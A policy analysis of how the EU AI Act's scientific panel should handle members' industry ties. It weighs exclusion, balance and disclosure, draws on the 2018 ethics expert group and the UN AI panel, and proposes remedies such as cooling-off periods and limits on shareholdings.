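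Court cases are also likely to expose only some of the panel's conflicts. A developer has good reason to sue if a member with a stake in its rival helped to get it fined, but not if a member who owns shares in the developer persuaded her colleagues not to issue an alert. In the second case there may be no decision to challenge, and members of the public would rarely have the right to challenge one in court anyway. They could complain to the European Ombudsman, as the critic of the dental experts did, but the Ombudsman can't force the panel to vote again.

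## Whether to exclude, disclose or balance industry ties

The medicines cases show which ties can undo a particular decision, but they don't settle whom the Commission should appoint to the panel. ICCL wants to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. Kai Zenner would accept members with industry ties, provided enough other members have none. The Commission asks members to disclose their ties and can then keep them off work those ties affect.

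### The case for exclusion

ICCL wrote to the Commission in September 2024, a few weeks before the draft regulation came out. It argued that AI companies had spent years setting up think tanks and funding academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that this made conflicts of interest on the panel impossible to manage. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote in a 2008 book on industry and health science that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

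Recusal keeps an expert out of a meeting but doesn't undo her earlier influence. She may have helped design the benchmark her colleagues are using in the case, or persuaded them months ago that a certain kind of risk is exaggerated.

The Act doesn't go as far as Michaels. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, Article 68(4) requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, and there would be little to manage if no member could have one. But the Commission writes the selection criteria, so it could adopt ICCL's rule in its next call without changing the Act.

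Exclusion works only if enough experts without conflicts can cover all eight areas in the call. The Commission could appoint fewer than 60 people, although national quotas would then take up a larger share of the seats. ICCL thought a shortage was unlikely but suggested that, if one arose, experts with conflicts could be considered for the Advisory Forum. There they could still give the Commission general advice, but they could not help with alerts and confidential files.

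ICCL also cited Tommaso Valletti, a former Commission chief economist, who shares the worry that neutral academics have become rare. If he is right, the Commission has more reason to fear industry influence but will also find it harder to fill a panel with people free of it.

The most serious objection to excluding people with industry ties is that the panel might be unable to check what developers tell it. Members who have never tested a frontier model might not know what to ask about a reassuring result, and the panel would then still depend on the developer.

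Researchers at Umeå University criticised the United Nations' AI panel on similar grounds in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel warns in its report about developers assessing their own systems, yet takes much of its evidence from developers or people close to them. They argue that a panel's independence also depends on whose evidence it accepts.

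ICCL's supporters could reply that people can learn to test models without ties to the company they are checking. Academics can practise on open models, and the Commission can order access to closed ones. This is a reasonable reply, but building expertise this way takes time, and the AI Office is already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

The letter also doesn't specify how old a tie must be before it stops counting. If former jobs don't count, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton could stay on the panel. The members from Apollo Research, METR and FAR.AI probably could not, because their organisations accept fees or free model access from developers. Exclusion would therefore remove few of the panel's known members, but it would remove most of those with recent experience of testing unreleased models.

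### The case for balance

Zenner argues that the best people in AI often have "touchpoints with industry" through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He accepts this if the panel has "a decent number" of members without such ties and is impartial as a group. He takes the drafting of the Code of Practice as his model and gives the vice-chairs' hands-on expertise and long hours much of the credit for the Code's adoption.

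Zenner doesn't say what a decent number is, but Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested numbers for the UN panel in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with current direct ties, or significant indirect ones, to industry or government, would write the main report. Separate working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have their own advisory council.

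Three people would be 15% to 20% of a group that size. The same share of the EU panel would be nine to 12 members, more than the seven known to have worked for evaluators or frontier developers. The proposal also doesn't count former employees as having ties. By this standard the panel looks fairly well balanced, unless the other members' declarations show many more current ties.

Balancing the panel requires fewer experts without industry ties than excluding ties does, but those experts must know enough to challenge the members who have them. If the only member who understands a test for deception works for a company that AI developers pay, the other members can't correct her, however many there are.

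A more basic problem is that opposing ties don't always cancel out. An expert with shares in OpenAI and another with shares in Google may disagree about which company's model is more dangerous, but both gain if the panel recommends a benchmark that every model can pass. The Court of Justice has also rejected the idea that making a decision collectively cancels out one member's influence.

Zenner's defenders could answer by applying the idea to each task. The Commission could allow at most one person with industry ties on a team of three, and never as rapporteur. That would probably be enough for weak ties, such as an old job or a small grant to a member's university, but not for a large current stake in a competitor, because even one adviser with such a stake could give a fined developer grounds to go to court.

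Balance has an advantage if industry money mainly affects which academics get funded. Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project*, told EUobserver that money doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. He worries that academics who are critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for their grants, so friendlier views become too common in the field. In that case, appointing some critics would do more than recusing a professor from work on her funder, which would achieve little because she would hold the same views about every developer.

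### The 2018 expert group

The Commission has previously put industry and its critics in the same group. In 2018 it set up a high-level expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policies and investments. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), its 56 members were 26 business representatives, 21 academics, six people from civil society and three from public agencies. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies.

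At least 35 of the 56 members, or 63%, either represented business or belonged to an institution with industry ties. But some of the nine counted because of their institution worked at large ones such as the Technical University of Munich, where a professor may never receive company money.

The fiercest argument was about "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should ban. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who led the work on them, told EUobserver that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, had told him to remove the word "non-negotiable". He said industry representatives had threatened to leave if it stayed. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, another member, Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation, says the director of the trade association DigitalEurope made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. The director declined to comment.

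These accounts come from people who lost the argument, but they agree on the outcome. Business had less than half the seats, so if Metzinger is right, the threat of a walkout mattered more than votes. The same threat would be much weaker on the scientific panel, because members serve as individuals and the Commission has a reserve list. Industry didn't win every argument in 2018. Other members refused when Google's representative suggested copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the EU's text.

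The group is a better comparison for the Advisory Forum than for the panel, because the Commission included companies on purpose. Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, explained in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) that the Commission had needed businesses of different types and sizes. He gave the group's final size as 50, with 23 members (46%) from industry.

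The experts who served in a personal capacity are more relevant to the panel. Breton said that they had to be free of any circumstances that could create a conflict of interest, and that the Commission had examined their declarations to check this. On paper, the rule was close to what ICCL later wanted for the panel.

One member, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. He said that he was an independent member and that Google had not taken part in his selection or interfered in his work. Another, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, ran a laboratory with funding from Google and Microsoft, and said his funders did not influence his research or advice.

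Both may be right, but outsiders couldn't see what the experts had declared or how officials had assessed it, because the Commission refused to release the declarations on the grounds that they contained personal data. A strict rule is of limited use if nobody can check how the Commission applies it. The scientific panel's declarations are public, which is an improvement, but the Commission doesn't publish its assessments of them.

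### Disclosure and recusal

The Commission's approach assumes that an interest isn't always a conflict. It can work only if experts report their interests fully, officials judge those interests well, and recusal from the affected work removes most of a conflict's influence.

It also requires experts whose ties are to different companies. Suppose six members can test a model for deception, and each has ties to two of the three leading developers, with the ties spread evenly. In a case about any one developer, four of the six have to stand aside, which leaves two people for a team of three. If each member had ties to only one developer, four would remain and the Commission could fill the team.

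Ties to competitors make this harder, given the Court's reasoning on rival medicines. If each of the six had a strong current tie to a frontier developer, all six would have to stand aside in every case about any frontier developer. For large shareholdings and similar interests, recusal therefore has almost the same effect as exclusion, except that the member keeps her seat. Recusal works best for weaker ties that matter only in cases about one company.

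The Commission has had trouble getting people to disclose their ties in other settings. It asked participants in its workshops on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, to list any affiliation with the companies concerned. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, found that most participants with known ties had not disclosed them, including law and lobbying firms that worked for the companies. Panel members have more reason to be honest, because they sign a formal declaration and can lose their seats. But judging by the workshops, people often don't think of a client or funder as an affiliation.

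### Does disclosure correct bias?

Even complete disclosure may not protect the people who receive the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Other students, who could examine the jar more closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones.

Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested higher figures. They inflated their figures even more when they knew the estimators had been told about the incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than estimators who hadn't been told about the incentive.

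*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes a later experiment in which people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow her advice, partly because rejecting it could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the members of a scientific panel have reputations to protect, and many can challenge each other's reasoning. But when a team of three has read a developer's confidential documents, the other 57 members are in much the same position as the students who saw the jar from a distance. Even if they know that the rapporteur owns shares in a competitor, they can't tell from that how far to correct her summary.

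The experiments therefore support combining disclosure with recusal. They also suggest two easy improvements. The secretariat, rather than the member, could tell the panel about the member's interest, and the panel could vote on alerts by secret ballot. But with a secret ballot, the public couldn't check whether members' votes followed their interests.

Disclosure can also discourage conflicts before anyone gives advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A candidate for the panel might sell her shares in an AI company because she doesn't want to list them. Some ties are harder to end, since an evaluator can hardly make her employer drop its largest client.

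### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI relies heavily on disclosure. It has 40 members, appointed in February 2026, and publishes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. They also serve in a personal capacity, and the UN presents this and the disclosure rule as its way of keeping their advice impartial.

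According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, the document that set up the UN's AI panel didn't specify how the panel would make its rules of procedure. At the UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity, member states decide on such rules, including conflict-of-interest policies.

In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN panel's preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture. But they considered disclosure alone "insufficient" and wanted a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on recusal and more balanced teams of authors. Ahmed reported that in September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest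 over the panel's ties to AI companies' funders.

Yoshua Bengio, a member of the EU panel, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He has a distant link to Anthropic through his non-profit, LawZero. Independently of Ahmed's report, Fortune (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, whose main donor invested early in Anthropic, among LawZero's backers.

Bias would be more serious on the EU panel than on the UN panel, because the EU panel's advice can contribute to a fine. The UN panel can't set or enforce rules, so a biased passage in its report might mislead governments but wouldn't directly cost a company anything. But the EU panel's published declarations and its ban on industry jobs and contracts give it stronger safeguards.

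### Remedies and their costs

The EU could introduce most of the obvious remedies without changing the AI Act. Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to include rules for applying the principles of independence and transparency. This requirement seems broad enough to cover more detailed recusal rules.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Simplest way to introduce it |
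|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Recent jobs and contracts | Selection criteria in the next call |
| Limit on shareholdings | Investments in developers | Selection criteria in the next call |
| Published recusals | Doubts about who took part | The secretariat's own decision, or the rules of procedure |
| Experts with conflicts as witnesses | Loss of inside knowledge | Hearings under Article 7(5) |
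| Public evaluators and computing power | Dependence on developers' money | EU or national budgets |

How many experts a cooling-off period would exclude depends heavily on the date it is counted back from. A 12-month wait would have excluded Brundage by a month if counted back from the application deadline, but not if counted back from his appointment. A two-year wait before appointment would have excluded him and perhaps Karl Tuyls, who left the start-up H in 2024, but not Hilton.

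It might be better to apply the wait only to tasks about the former employer. Brundage could then advise on Google straight away but would have to wait to advise on OpenAI. This would also avoid some of the doubts about people who have only paused their industry roles. In Transparency International EU's *civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*, campaigners argue that Jim Hagemann Snabe's suspended seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai may still influence him as the EU's AI envoy.

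Making members wait two years after leaving the panel before taking an industry job would be harder to justify. Panel work is part-time and often unpaid, so a young evaluator would be giving up those jobs for very little. The Commission could instead require members to report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks begin, and to do no panel work on that company until they end.

A limit on shareholdings would probably do the most good for the least harm, because recusal works badly for shares and owners can often sell them. The limit should cover direct holdings, including share options, in companies that develop general-purpose models. If it covered every AI provider, it could apply to shares in an ordinary bank. Pension and index funds should be exempt.

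The limit would still be hard on some people. Shares in an unlisted company can be difficult to sell, and a former employee might face a large tax bill if they sold. The Commission could reduce the burden by letting candidates sell after it selects them but before they take their seats, so that unsuccessful applicants wouldn't have to sell.

The regulation does not stop the secretariat from publishing recusals. The main drawback is that announcing a member's recusal from a case about Anthropic, for example, might reveal an investigation that the AI Office wanted to keep confidential. The secretariat could wait until the case was public or closed. It should also leave out the reason for a recusal when that concerns a relative's job or savings.

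The panel could hear from people with conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. Article 7(5) allows hearings with "stakeholders", whom the European Commission's call describes as "external". The procedure therefore suits an engineer from an AI developer better than a recused panel member, whose evidence might need its own provision in the rules of procedure.

A witness can explain how companies usually test for a danger and where those tests tend to fail. But she wouldn't see the confidential documents in the case, so she couldn't say whether the developer had made the usual mistakes. Non-disclosure agreements may also limit what she can say, and companies may hold back because the Commission publishes the conclusions.

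Regular hearings might work better than occasional ones. Morse and colleagues think industry professionals, who have "unparalleled information" about AI's capabilities and risks, may share more of it if they meet the experts on a fixed schedule. They suggested at least three meetings a year. The EU panel could schedule its own hearings similarly.

Funding public evaluators and computing power is the only one of these remedies that adds to the supply of experts who can evaluate frontier models without company money. It is also the slowest and most expensive. An EU equivalent of the UK's AI Security Institute would compete with developers for the same people and would probably have to pay some of them much more than an academic salary.

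Public funding also creates dependence. Morse and colleagues would exclude people with current government ties from their main expert committee, as well as those with industry ties. If the AI Office funded an evaluator's whole budget, her staff might hesitate to tell the panel that the Office had misjudged a model. Funding her through national research agencies or a separate EU budget line would reduce that risk.

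Computing power is easier to buy than expertise. With enough computing power, university researchers could test open models more thoroughly. For closed models, the EU could pay market prices for evaluators' use, so they would no longer need free tokens. But developers could still refuse to let evaluators test an unreleased model unless the Commission had ordered the evaluation.
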